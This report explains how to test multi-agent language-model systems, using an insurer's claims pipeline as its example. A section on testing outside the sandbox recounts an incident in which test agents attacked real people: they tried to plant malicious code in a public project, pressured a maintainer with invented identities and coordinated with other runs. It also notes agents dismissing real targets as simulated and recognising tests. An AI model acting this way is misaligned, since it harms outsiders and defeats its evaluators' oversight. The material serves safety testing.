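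Two studies from June 2026 help explain this by adding a pull towards an opinion the model already favours. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) found that including this pull reduced the error in predicting a group's average opinion by up to 88%. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026) estimated the favoured opinion, or "anchor", of each of three agents that diagnosed diseases together over five rounds. The final opinions lay within the range of the estimated anchors in 74%, 74% and 60% of runs for the three models tested.

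Anchors clearly improved predictions for only one model, Llama 3.1 70B, when tested on runs that the researchers had left out of the fitting. Simple averaging may be enough for some models. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) reports that it fits DeepSeek V3 agents very well and Mistral Large agents least well.

An anchor can stabilise a group. Pokharel and Dantu estimated its average strength at about 0.34 per round. If each of the two invented agents also moved 34% of the way back to the right figure every round, their larger eigenvalue would fall from 1.1 to 0.76 and their shared error would shrink towards zero. But an anchor can also pull agents towards a wrong answer. The Llama groups, which had the clearest anchors, gave the correct diagnosis in 43% of runs, the lowest share of the three models.

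These findings conflict less with the committee experiments than they seem to. Yazici and colleagues mainly measured the distance between agents within a run, while Shimao and colleagues measured the distance between runs. In the same system, agents can move closer together within each run while the runs move apart, just as the two invented agents disagree less while their shared error grows. Some conflict remains, because a strong pull towards one opinion should also bring separate runs together.

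The type of question may explain the rest. Yang started groups from different average opinions and checked whether the differences lasted. On debatable topics, such as nuclear power, they persisted almost unchanged with all four models tested. On whether the Earth is flat, groups moved towards the model's own answer with three of the four models, and only with Gemini 3.5 Flash did they average their starting opinions. A committee choosing among three defensible health policies may have no strong default answer to move towards, so wording could affect the result more. The same could be true of a borderline insurance claim, while the decision on a claim for a loss that the policy plainly excludes should be more stable.

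### Why "chaos" is a loose word here

*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) describes a chaotic system as one that is deterministic, never settles into repetition and makes even infinitesimally small differences grow exponentially. A positive exponent in a 20-round experiment does not establish chaos, and Shimao and colleagues do not claim that it does.

Differences between texts cannot be infinitesimal, because the smallest possible edit changes one character. Two deterministic runs that receive the same text never separate. A committee that always picks the highest-scoring token and remembers a limited number of arguments has a finite number of possible states, so it must eventually repeat itself, though this would probably take much longer than any real meeting.

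Short runs are another problem because a line fitted to rounds 3 to 20 has only 18 points, which may not be enough to distinguish exponential growth from a quick rise that levels off. The distance between two committees also cannot exceed √2, or about 1.4, when each committee's preferences for the three options add up to 1.

The numbers inside a model vary much more finely than text, but computers round them. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) changed a model's input in extremely small steps. Most steps had no effect on its internal result, but a few made it jump suddenly. With slightly larger changes, rounding errors dominated, and with still larger ones, the real change in the input outweighed the rounding. Jaca and colleagues similarly found that nearby runs of a single reasoning model separated in jumps and then stayed within bounds, which they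 regard as a sign of chaos. A tester who relies on a single average exponent can therefore miss both the long stretches of little change and the few decisive jumps.

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) reviewed about 200 papers in November 2026 and rated how well the evidence supports each analogy between language models and dynamical systems. In these ratings, "proved" means proved for a mathematical model of the system, which may be simpler than the real one. Five of the ratings for text generation are relevant here.

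| Concept | Counterpart in text generation | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic orbit | A model repeats the same phrase in a loop | Measured |
| Escape caused by noise | Random choice of tokens ends such a loop | Proved and measured |
| Lyapunov exponent | Nearby generations diverge | Measured |
| Synchronisation | Interacting models develop collective behaviour | Proved |
| Basin of attraction | Some prompts lead into loops and others do not | Conjectured |

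The third rating needs care because Farid writes later in the same review that nobody has measured the exponent for text generation, and he lists this as an open problem. Seeing nearby texts diverge is easier than establishing that they do so at a consistent rate. Farid also points out that a model's state during generation includes everything written so far, so it keeps growing and never returns to an earlier value. Many classical theorems about long-run behaviour therefore do not apply directly. He also considers it an open question whether delayed feedback destabilises loops of agents, despite Itkin's results for a linear model.

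"Sensitive to small changes" is therefore a more accurate description of these committees than "chaotic". A team can also measure sensitivity without settling whether the committees are chaotic in the mathematical sense.

### A stability test for the claims system

The insurer could begin with 30 claims, many of them borderline, and write nine paraphrases of each letter. Someone who knows the policies should check that every paraphrase keeps the facts, because a changed date or cause of damage might justify a different payment. The paraphrases should vary the wording as well as the formatting. *AgentDiff* (2026) found that, at matched severity, rewording caused deeper divergence than changes in presentation.

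The team should also vary text elsewhere, such as in the policy document or a tool's output. *AgentPerturb* (2026) found that agents' sensitivity depended more on which part of the task the researchers changed than on the type of change.

Next, the team runs the original letter ten times and each of the ten versions once. In every round, it records the amount that each agent proposes and takes the average, which gives one figure per run. If aᵢ(t) is that figure for run i in round t, the divergence among R runs is

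D(t) = the average of |aᵢ(t) − aⱼ(t)| over all R(R − 1)/2 pairs

The team calculates this separately for the repeated runs and for the different wordings. If the two curves are about equal, changing the wording adds little variation beyond the system's ordinary randomness. If the curve for the wordings is clearly higher, the system is reacting to differences that should not matter.

Exponential growth in D(t) appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. For example, if D rises from £20 in round 3 to £80 in round 12, the exponent is ln(80/20)/9, or about 0.15, and the distance doubles every four and a half rounds. The team should fit the line only to the part before the curve levels off. It should also report the amounts, since a rise from 20p to 80p over the same rounds has the same exponent but no practical importance. Ten runs form 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because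 each run appears in nine of them. To estimate the uncertainty, the team can repeatedly resample whole claims and recalculate the curve.

The same letters should then go to the decision agent alone, in one arrangement for an immediate answer and in another with as many rounds to reconsider as the pair had. Growth in the differences is evidence that the interaction is responsible only if it exceeds the growth the lone agent produces. With 20 runs per claim in each of the three arrangements, the test takes 1,800 runs.

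Recorded messages can make some of these tests cheaper. In *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, Li, Huo and Johnson (2026) connected two identical copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so that one received the other's messages but sent none back. One category of output made up about 25% of the receiver's rounds, compared with about 4% when either copy ran alone. Messages recorded from a third copy had nearly the same effect as live ones. The insurer could therefore use recordings to test an agent that receives messages from another agent but doesn't influence it. In a separate example, delivering five messages in reverse order changed the receiver's answers, so message order is worth varying too. Both results need checking on current models, which differ greatly from GPT-2.

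The insurer should set its limits before the test, for instance that no paraphrase may change whether a claim is accepted and that amounts may differ by at most £50. If the system fails and the curve keeps rising, the team can shorten the agents' memory or stop the discussion after fewer rounds, then repeat the test. If the amounts already differ widely in the first round, changing the discussion won't solve the problem, and the team should work on how the individual agents read the letter. For borderline claims that remain sensitive to wording, the insurer could run two or three paraphrases in normal operation and send the claim to a reviewer whenever the decisions differ. A test with two agents can't rule out the sudden shifts that may occur in much larger populations.

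## Can tipping points be predicted or seen coming?

A tipping point is a value of some condition, such as the number of claims arriving each day, at which a small further change moves the system to a very different state. A team can try to calculate the tipping point from measurements of the system's parts, or watch the running system for signs that it is approaching it.

### Why a system looks safe until just below the threshold

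Suppose customers who wait more than ten days send their claim again. The duplicate takes up the reviewers' time and may push another claim past ten days, and that customer then writes again too. Let R be the average number of further late claims that each late claim causes. One late claim causes R others directly, those cause R² more, and the expected total, including the first, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

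as long as R is below 1. Above 1, a cascade can keep growing until it runs out of claims to delay.

R rises as the reviewers lose spare time, because a duplicate delays nobody when they have hours to spare. Cascade size rises much less evenly. The last column below is based on the assumption that the number of further late claims follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent chance events, so the probability of none is e^(−R).

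| R | Expected total of late claims | Chance that the first late claim causes no others |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% |

Raising R from 0.5 to 0.7 adds about one late claim to the average cascade, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 90. A team that tests only up to 0.7 would probably extend the gentle slope it sees in a straight line. Single tests are no better as a guide, since more than a third of cascades still stop at the first claim when R is 0.99. Even at 1.5, well above the threshold, about 42% of cascades die out by themselves. A team that deliberately delays one claim and sees no lasting effect has therefore learned little. When R is 1.5, three such tests would all end harmlessly about 7% of the time.

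Measuring R directly is more informative than waiting for a large cascade. Over many cascades, R is the share of late claims that another late claim caused. If the insurer finds 1,000 late claims and can trace 900 of them to duplicates, R is about 0.9, and a further 10% rise, to about 0.99, would make the average cascade ten times as large. The insurer can measure R this way only if its traces record why each claim was late.

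### Predicting a cascade from one agent's behaviour

A single number is enough for prediction when every failure has the same effect, but language-model agents may react differently depending on how many others have already acted. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) measured these reactions in one agent at a time and used them to predict cascades among 1,000 agents.

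The agents decided whether to share a social media post. Two of the four posts were about migration, one was about police funding and one was about gun ownership. A few randomly chosen agents shared the post at the start. Each time more of an agent's contacts had shared it, the agent received a prompt with the post and the number of contacts who had shared it, such as 2 out of 10, and answered yes or no. The cascade ended when a round produced no new sharers.

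All the agents ran on the same open model, which has 7 billion parameters. Because the prompt contained only the post and the two counts, the researchers could give the model the same prompts outside the population. For each post, they ran every combination of counts 200 times, for agents with up to 155 contacts, which took about two million queries.

Turning these answers into a prediction takes two steps. The first is to account for agents being asked repeatedly. If an agent shares with probability 10% when one contact has shared, 20% when two have and 30% when three have, the chance that it has shared by the third request is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%.

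The second step uses mean-field theory, which replaces each agent's particular contacts with average ones. The calculation assumes that every contact has shared with the same probability q, uses the measured answers to work out what fraction of agents would then share, and takes that fraction as the next value of q. This repeats until q stops changing. With few initial sharers, q may settle at a low value, and the cascade stays small. With slightly more, q may no longer settle there and instead climb until most agents have shared. The tipping point is the number of initial sharers at which this happens.

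The predictions closely matched the full simulations, including the tipping points. The largest exception was the post about police funding, which spread slightly earlier than predicted. Baumann and Starnini expected this agreement because the agents could respond only to what the researchers had measured. The predictions failed when they left out the number of contacts, which is more revealing than the agreement.

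### Why an average response gives the wrong answer

An agent shared a post with a probability of at most 0.01 when it saw that 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but with a probability between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post, when it saw that 20 of 100 had. The fraction is the same in both cases, so a curve that uses only the fraction can't fit both.

In one type of network, most agents had between three and five contacts, but a few had more than a hundred. The researchers took an average that gave every number of contacts equal weight, so agents with ten or more contacts accounted for 94% of the average, though they were only 11% of the population. These agents could also be persuaded by a smaller fraction of their contacts. Using this average, the researchers therefore predicted that a tiny number of initial sharers would be enough to spread a post through the whole network. When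 they kept the number of contacts in the calculation, the result was between 4% and 13% of the agents, depending on the post. The average still gave the wrong result when they weighted each number of contacts by how common it was.

Predictions based on the average can also miss a cascade. An agent with three contacts, one of whom had shared the post about guns, shared it with probability 0.82, while the average when a third of contacts had shared it was 0.45. In a sparse network, where many agents had few contacts, the post reached about 73% of agents once 1.6% shared it at the start, a jump that didn't appear in predictions based on the average. Because the direction of the error depends on the post, a team can't correct for it with a fixed safety margin.

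Small errors in the measured answers matter most near the tipping point, where the network amplifies them. The amplification factor has the same form as the cascade formula, 1/(1 − R), so it grows without limit as R approaches 1. A prediction can therefore be accurate overall but unreliable about whether a particular cascade will take off.

The study used one small model, one prompt and artificial networks, and its agents had no memory. An agent that remembers refusing a post may be more likely to refuse it again, which would make the calculation for repeated requests wrong. Agents in real use may also see who shared something and what they wrote. A team could measure the effect of each factor, but every factor added multiplies the number of queries.

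Mean-field theory suits the claims system poorly because the system has six different components instead of a thousand similar agents, but the warning about averages still applies. Suppose the reviewers miss 2% of errors when their queue is short and 30% when it is long, and the queue is long one day in ten. Their average miss rate is 4.8%, which matches neither kind of day and hides the high rate on long-queue days, when a cascade could start. The insurer should measure the miss rate at several queue lengths.

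### Conventions and committed minorities

Populations of agents can also tip from one convention to another. A convention is a choice that works because others make it too, such as writing the day before the month. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Ashery and colleagues in which language-model agents formed shared conventions spontaneously. A committed minority, meaning agents that keep to an alternative whatever the others do, could then tip the population to it.

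Studies of people usually put the committed minority needed to tip a population at about 20–30%. Using that figure as a safety limit for agents would be risky. Baumann and Starnini cite work on networks of language-model agents in which far fewer committed agents were enough when they held well-connected positions. If an insurer ran hundreds of intake agents that read each other's notes, and an update missed a few of them, their positions in the network could matter as much as their number.

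A threshold may also depend on how long the test lasts. Shymanski and colleagues simulated programmed agents that adopt whichever convention is more common among their current neighbours and in their memory. Committed agents never switched convention but could swap places with a neighbour. In many of the simulations, the minority convention always took over eventually, and movement by the committed agents sped this up more than any other factor. These agents were much simpler than language models, but a team that sees no change after 100 rounds should still check whether the minority convention is spreading before concluding that the established one is stable.

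### Why slow recovery can be a warning

Predicting a tipping point from the individual agents requires access to them and a great many queries, while monitoring needs only a record of the running system. Monitoring relies on critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it approaches some kinds of tipping point.

Let x(t) be the amount by which some quantity, such as the length of the reviewers' queue, differs from its normal level on day t. A simple model is

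x(t+1) = φx(t) + noise

where φ, between 0 and 1, is the share of a disturbance that remains the next day. The noise stands for new disturbances, which are independent of each other and of x(t). At φ = 0.5, half of a disturbance disappears within a day. At φ = 0.9, that takes between six and seven days.

The autocorrelation is the correlation between one day's value and the next. To find it, multiply both sides of the equation by x(t) and take the average. The noise term averages to zero, which leaves φ times the variance of x. Dividing by the variance gives an autocorrelation of exactly φ. To find the variance V, square both sides and take the average. If s² is the variance of the noise, then V = φ²V + s², so

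V = s²/(1 − φ²)

The variance is 1.33 times that of the noise when φ is 0.5, and 5.3 times when φ is 0.9. Both measures rise as recovery slows, even if the disturbances don't grow.

The two invented agents that discussed repair costs show how this could help. The pair became unstable when b, the share of the other's error that each agent adopted, exceeded 0.4. For their shared error, φ is 0.6 + b, so if b rises from 0.1 to 0.35, φ rises from 0.7 to 0.95 while the pair is still stable. The Lyapunov exponent, here ln φ, approaches zero from below. A team that recorded the agents' average error could see the rise in φ before the estimates began to drift.

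Detecting a rise in autocorrelation requires a lot of data. With n observations, the standard error of the measured autocorrelation is roughly √((1 − φ²)/n), where φ is the true autocorrelation. If the insurer records its queue for 100 working days and φ is 0.5, the 95% range for the measured value is about 0.33 to 0.67, so a rise to 0.6 could easily go unnoticed for months.

### Drones with damaged propellers

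Drones provide some of the clearest evidence that the method can work in an engineered system. A drone's controller constantly corrects small errors, so damage may have little visible effect until the drone suddenly shoots upwards or crashes. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes 247 flights of an autonomous four-propeller drone with 0%, 10% or 15% damage to a propeller's blades. The drone still followed its course closely at 10% damage, sometimes lost control at 15% in demanding flights, and consistently lost control at about 30%.

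The researchers calculated the autocorrelation of each rotor's speed over a moving window, after removing slow trends. They compared damaged and undamaged flights using the probability of superiority, which is the chance that a randomly chosen value from the damaged group is higher than one from the undamaged group. A value of 0.5 means no difference. The result was 0.59 at 10% damage, which is too low to judge a single flight by. It was a more useful 0.76 at 15% damage, but at that level the drone was already at some risk of losing control.

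The signal reflected weaknesses that the researchers had not deliberately created. Damage to the rear rotors raised it more than damage to the front ones, probably because the battery at the back made the rear rotors work harder. But the method needs a healthy reference for comparison, and it does not identify the fault or show how far away the tipping point is. The drones also used conventional controllers rather than trained models.

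van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, explain how to choose what to measure. They recommend the controller's output or the response of the motors, because a good controller can hide trouble from any measure of performance. In one simulation, a controller balanced a pendulum on a moving cart. When the researchers doubled the force that tended to topple it, the average tilt stayed below 0.003 radians, while the median autocorrelation rose from 0.74 to 0.79. When they tripled the force, the pendulum fell in 98% of runs.

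In the claims system, the reviewers correct errors, so the insurer might learn more from how many decisions they change, or how late they work, than from the number of wrong payments.

The same study shows that a weakness can go undetected in calm conditions. In real flights, a hovering drone that had lost about 14.5% of one rotor's thrust gave no higher reading than a healthy drone. Its reading was higher only when it flew a figure of eight. At a loss of 21.5%, the reading was higher even while hovering, and all five figure-of-eight flights ended in a crash or included uncontrolled climbs.

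### Forecasts and false alarms

*Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (van Beers, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to warn of loss of control during flight, and tests it on 91 real losses of control by four drones. The method uses several detectors, each of which uses data from a time window of a different length. If the drone is approaching instability, the detector with the shortest window usually responds first, and the delay before the next one responds helps to estimate how much time is left.

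The method gave up to 0.9 seconds of warning, which is useful for a controller that makes thousands of adjustments a second. It detected 90 of the 91 events as intended, and in the remaining flight it gave the warning too early, before the dangerous manoeuvre had begun. It also worked on two drones without the researchers retuning its main settings, although on one of them the forecast time was wrong by about three seconds on average.

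Across the four drones, 5 of the 31 flights without a loss of control had false alarms. One of these alarms followed worrying oscillations in the rotor speeds, so it may have been reasonable. Still, if the same rate held in ordinary use and a drone lost control once in 1,000 flights, there would be about 161 false alarms for every real one. A brief automatic correction might be worth making that often, but an insurer could not stop all payments 161 times to prevent one failure.

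### A simulated society of agents

In *Human Values Matter* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for critical slowing down in communities of language-model agents running on GPT-4o. The agents worked in shared factories, exchanged messages, and could give each other resources or attack each other. Each needed about one unit of resources a day to survive. In some communities, the researchers told about half the agents to reject a particular value, such as benevolence.

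The researchers used the changes in population to estimate two population levels for each type of community. Populations tended to return to the higher level but to collapse if they fell below the lower one. The smaller the gap between the two levels, the fewer losses a community could survive.

| Instruction to about half the agents | Gap between the two levels | Autocorrelation of the population |
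|---|---|---|
| Reject benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 |
| Reject power | 11.2 | 0.989 |
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Reject tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 |

The autocorrelation rises as the gap narrows, as the theory predicts. But both columns come from the same simulations, so neither independently confirms the other. The recovery times are also long compared with the runs. At an autocorrelation of 0.985, half of a disturbance would remain after 46 days, and the simulations lasted at most 50 or 100 days. The communities started with 3 to 33 agents, and growth towards the higher level may also have raised the autocorrelation. Zhang and colleagues compared different types of community but did not test whether autocorrelation rises in a single community before it collapses.

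### Shifts that come without warning

Critical slowing down appears only when a system approaches certain kinds of tipping point gradually. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways a system can change abruptly without critical slowing down.

A system can tip without first becoming slower to recover. The simplest cause is a sudden shock, as when Cloudflare's routing software crashed as soon as the feature file exceeded its limit. Chance disturbances can also push a system into another state while its ability to recover is unchanged, as when two storms hit the insurer in the same week. Conditions may also change too fast for the signal to build up. If the number of claims rose gradually over a year, the reviewers' queue would take longer and longer to return to normal, but if it tripled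 overnight, the queue could pass the tipping point before anyone had collected enough data to notice.

Conversely, a warning sign can appear when there is no tipping point. The simple equation assumes that each day's noise is independent of the previous day's. If a wet month brings in extra claims day after day, the autocorrelation rises even though the reviewers recover just as quickly as before. Proverbio and colleagues also cite studies suggesting that several well-known shifts in ecology and climate may not have been critical transitions, which would help explain why the warning signs performed poorly in those cases.

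Their own study looked at honeybee colonies. Mathematical models of a colony have a tipping point with critical slowing down, so a warning is possible in principle. In simulations, however, the signal became statistically reliable only after about 1,600 days of records. With one year of records, no lasting signal appeared, no matter how often the researchers sampled.

They then examined real temperatures from ten hives, recorded every 20 minutes from August to November 2018. Five colonies were infested with mites, and four of those collapsed. The other five were treated and survived. The researchers scored each indicator by the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. This score is equivalent to the probability of superiority in the drone study, so 0.5 again means no better than chance.

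| Indicator | Score with daily averages | Score with readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in healthy colonies as well as in those that collapsed. The noise was strongly correlated over time. Temperature was also a poor guide to the number of bees, since in some hives it stayed steady while the colony shrank.

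With only ten hives, chance alone could produce scores from about 0.1 to 0.9, so we can't tell from the table whether an indicator is useless or fairly good. The simulations are stronger evidence that the method needs more data than a beekeeper can collect in time. The plain average temperature also did at least as well as the more sophisticated measures, so the insurer should check whether the autocorrelation of its queue gives any warning that the queue's length does not.

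### What this means for AI in use

None of these studies tested a warning signal on a deployed AI system. The drone results are encouraging because they come from real machines that failed. But a drone produces hundreds of readings a second and follows fairly stable physical laws, while an insurer may get one useful reading a day from a system that can change within hours.

Many changes to language-model systems are abrupt. When a supplier replaces the model or someone edits a prompt, the system may pass a tipping point in one step. Some processes are gradual, such as the feedback loop through the fraud classifier, but may produce too little data. If the insurer retrains the classifier every three months, it has only 12 observations after three years. With φ at 0.5, the standard error of the estimated autocorrelation would be about 0.25.

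The reviewers' queue is a better candidate because the insurer can measure it every hour and already has past records. The insurer could run the calculation on those records and count how often an alarm would have sounded before a real backlog, and how often in ordinary months. It would first have to adjust for regular patterns, since a queue that grows every Monday can look like one that is slow to recover.

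The insurer can also measure recovery directly by causing a small disturbance. Suppose the reviewers can settle 20 claims an hour. If 10 new claims arrive each hour, the reviewers will clear 60 extra test claims in six working hours. If 19 arrive, the same 60 will take 60 hours. The difference is large enough to see in a single trial, and the team doesn't need to assume anything about the noise. The test adds to the load, so the team should use fewer claims when the reviewers are already busy and set a load limit at which it withdraws them.

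## Where should the whole system be tested, and how long do the results hold?

The team could add those 60 extra claims to a computer model of the reviewers' queue, a copy of the claims system, or the real queue. Tests closer to real operation can reveal more interdependencies but can also do more harm. The results of any of these tests lose value as the system changes.

### From simulation to live experiments

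In a simulation, programs stand in for components and the world around them. An isolated test environment, or sandbox, runs the real software without access to real customers, bank accounts or outside services. In shadow running, a new version receives a copy of every live claim, and the team records its decisions without acting on them. In a staged release, the new version decides a small share of real claims, and the team raises that share in steps. In a live experiment, the team disturbs the working system on purpose, as in chaos engineering.

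| Where the test runs | Interdependencies it can show | What it hides | Harm it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Overload and rare combinations, such as a storm during a model update | Any influence that nobody built into the simulator | None directly, though a misleading result can lead to a bad decision |
| Isolated test environment | Exchanges between the real agents, tools and database | Real load, customers' reactions and other companies' systems | None if the isolation holds |
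| Shadow running | The new version's handling of the current mix of claims | Effects of its decisions on reviewers, customers and training data | Slower live service if both versions share capacity |
| Staged release | Reactions of real reviewers and customers | Overload that begins only at a larger share | Wrong payments to a limited number of customers |
| Live experiment | Unmapped dependencies, including those on staff and suppliers | Effects of faults too dangerous to inject | Wrong or late payments to anyone who relies on the disturbed part |

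Shadow running is less realistic for agents than for a component that gives a single answer. Suppose the new intake agent would ask a customer for a photograph of the damage, but the live agent doesn't. No photograph arrives, so the team never learns what the new version would have decided. The team also has to replace every tool that affects the outside world, or the shadow agent could email real customers. Since both versions call the same language model, shadow running roughly doubles the number of requests and could push the live agents over the supplier's limit.

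### Limits on a live experiment

The simplest way to limit harm is to expose few customers to the new version, but a small trial can hide an overload. Suppose the insurer receives 1,000 claims a day and its reviewers can settle 160. The current version sends them 10% of claims, and the new version would send them 30%.

| Share of claims the new version handles | Claims sent to reviewers per day | Growth of the queue per day |
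|---|---|---|
| 1% | 102 | 0 |
| 10% | 120 | 0 |
| 25% | 150 | 0 |
| 50% | 200 | 40 |
| 100% | 300 | 140 |

The queue starts to grow when the new version's share of claims passes 30%, after three stages that look safe. The team could predict this from the first stage if it measured how often the new version calls on the reviewers, as well as the length of the queue. After 20 days at a 1% share, the team would have 200 claims and could estimate how often the new version calls on reviewers, which is 30% of the time, to within about six percentage points.

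Comparing the two versions side by side can also mislead. If both send doubtful claims to the same queue, any delays the new version causes also affect the old version's customers, so the comparison understates the harm. The team can instead give all claims to one version for a few days and then to the other, with enough time between for any backlog to clear.

A stop condition is a result, chosen in advance, that ends the experiment. The insurer might stop if three of the first 200 claims lead to wrong payments. If the new version makes 4 wrong payments per thousand, as the system does in good conditions, this rule would stop the trial by chance about 5% of the time. If it makes 37 per thousand, the rule would stop it 98% of the time, and the third wrong payment would come after 81 claims on average. But the rule only works this quickly if staff check each payment promptly. If mistakes are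 found only through complaints a month later, a trial of ten claims a day will have exposed another 300 customers. The team should also set a stop condition for the reviewers' queue, since a backlog may harm customers outside the trial.

Finally, the team needs a tested way to return to the old version. Reinstalling the software is usually the easy part, because by then money may have left the bank, the agents may have saved notes from the trial, and the fraud classifier may have learned from decisions made during the trial. Reid and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints during long tasks so that an organisation can restore its agents to an earlier state. The insurer could also hold trial payments overnight and label every record from the trial so that it can exclude them from the training data.

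### An agent that acted outside its test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to weigh realism against containment. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

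In ten runs, an agent went beyond its task and acted against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and the institute investigated and found no resulting harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included unsanctioned actions.

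The agents used a connection that the institute had given them, so they did not break out of the sandbox. The behaviour began on 25 July, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of a security alert on 28 July. The alert came from general network monitoring, as the institute had no system for watching the test while it ran. Some runs also had a faulty task description, which led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond the task. The faulty description doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

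The internet connection also let separate runs affect each other. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. The 122 runs were therefore not fully independent, which makes it harder to estimate how often such behaviour occurs.

Realistic testing let UK AISI learn something it had not anticipated. A simulated internet contains only the people and projects its builders include, and a tester who did not expect an agent to pressure a software maintainer would have had little reason to include one. But the people outside the test had not agreed to take part, and the institute admits that in several cases human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, prevented a worse outcome.

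Once researchers know about a behaviour, they can study it in a contained environment. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. The paper recommends treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning suggests it believes it is in a simulation.

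Good behaviour in a sandbox is harder to interpret, because an agent may recognise the test and behave differently in real use. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* mentions an agent that worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity from inside a sandbox, despite countermeasures.

Isolation can also fail by accident. OpenAI reports that Irregular, a company that tests models' security skills, intended to keep its tests offline but connected them to the internet through a configuration error. Anthropic found four incidents in one partner's tests, in which the model had been told it was in an offline simulation. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that a fictional company name in one test matched a real web domain. A team can guard against both mistakes by trying to reach an outside address from the sandbox before every run, and by using made-up addresses that end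 in ".test", which nobody can register.

The institute paused its riskiest security tests after the incident. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the institute could resume most of its evaluations, with tighter internet controls, live monitoring and changes to test design. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. For the insurer, this means blocking outgoing email at the network level as well as telling the test agents not to send any.

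### Who can test the whole system

The insurer can build a copy of its own claims system, but not of a system that includes other companies' agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by how much governance interacting agents share, based on the pair that shares the least.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent, so it can copy the whole system, inject faults anywhere and stop everything. The claims system is under singular governance even if a supplier hosts the language model, because Reid and colleagues treat the insurer and the supplier as jointly deploying one agent.

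Under federated governance, several organisations accept shared rules, either by agreement or from a mediator such as a marketplace operator. Suppose the insurer's agents negotiate repairs with builders' agents on a shared platform. Neither side can test the whole system alone, but the platform operator could host a joint test if the rules required members to supply copies of their agents. The results would depend on the members' honesty, since a builder might supply a copy that negotiates less aggressively than the real agent.

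In an open environment, agents interact with unfamiliar agents on public infrastructure, and no authority governs them all, so nobody can order a test of the whole system. The insurer can still limit what its own agents may agree to without a person's approval, and test them against simulated unfamiliar agents.

A system can move from one setting to another without its owner noticing. Reid and colleagues write that organisations enter the later settings by choosing to operate there, but they warn that a system built for human customers starts interacting with an outside agent as soon as a customer uses one. If customers' agents start to write claim letters and answer the intake agent's questions, the insurer's earlier tests no longer cover the whole system. The insurer should therefore test with letters and replies from several common consumer agents before many of its customers use them.

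### Why test results expire

A customer's new agent is one of many changes that can make a test result out of date. Richard and colleagues divide the case for trusting a system into a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that evidence from the test applies to the system in use. Changes to the system weaken that argument. The supplier may update the language model, someone may give the decision agent a new tool, or the bank may change how it handles rejected payments. The agents' memory also changes with every claim they process.

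Suppose the supplier changes the model every three months on average, the insurer changes a tool every two months, and an outside partner changes something relevant every six months. Together these make one change a month, since 1/3 + 1/2 + 1/6 = 1. If the changes come at random, the chance that none has occurred t months after the test is

e^(−t)

The chance that the system is still unchanged since testing is 61% after two weeks, 37% after one month and 5% after three months. Many changes will be harmless, but a certificate renewed once a year would nearly always apply to a system that had changed since the team tested it.

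### Deciding when to test again

Richard and colleagues conclude that an organisation has to keep reconsidering its decision to use such a system. They recommend releasing it in stages, monitoring its behaviour and any drift in its goals, and re-baselining, or measuring it again to update the reference measurements. Where no test can settle a question, they would set conditions under which the existing evidence expires and make someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

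The team can apply this by keeping a frozen copy of the system as tested, including its prompts, tools and memory. If the share of correct decisions later falls from 95% to 90%, the team can run a sample of recent claims through both the frozen copy and the current system. If the frozen copy also gets 90% right, the claims have probably become harder. If it still gets 95% right, something in the system has changed. The team cannot make this comparison if the supplier withdraws the old model, so it should also save the old system's answers to a fixed set of claims.

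The replayed sample should include whole busy days with their original timing. If the team replays claims one at a time, the queue never fills, so the results could stay the same even if the interaction between the new form and the full queue got worse.

Some retests should happen automatically when a part changes. The team can use its dependency matrix to decide how much to retest. A change to the language model affects both agents and everything downstream of them, so it calls for testing the whole system. A change to the payment service, which has an empty row in the matrix, may require testing only the service and the connections into it.

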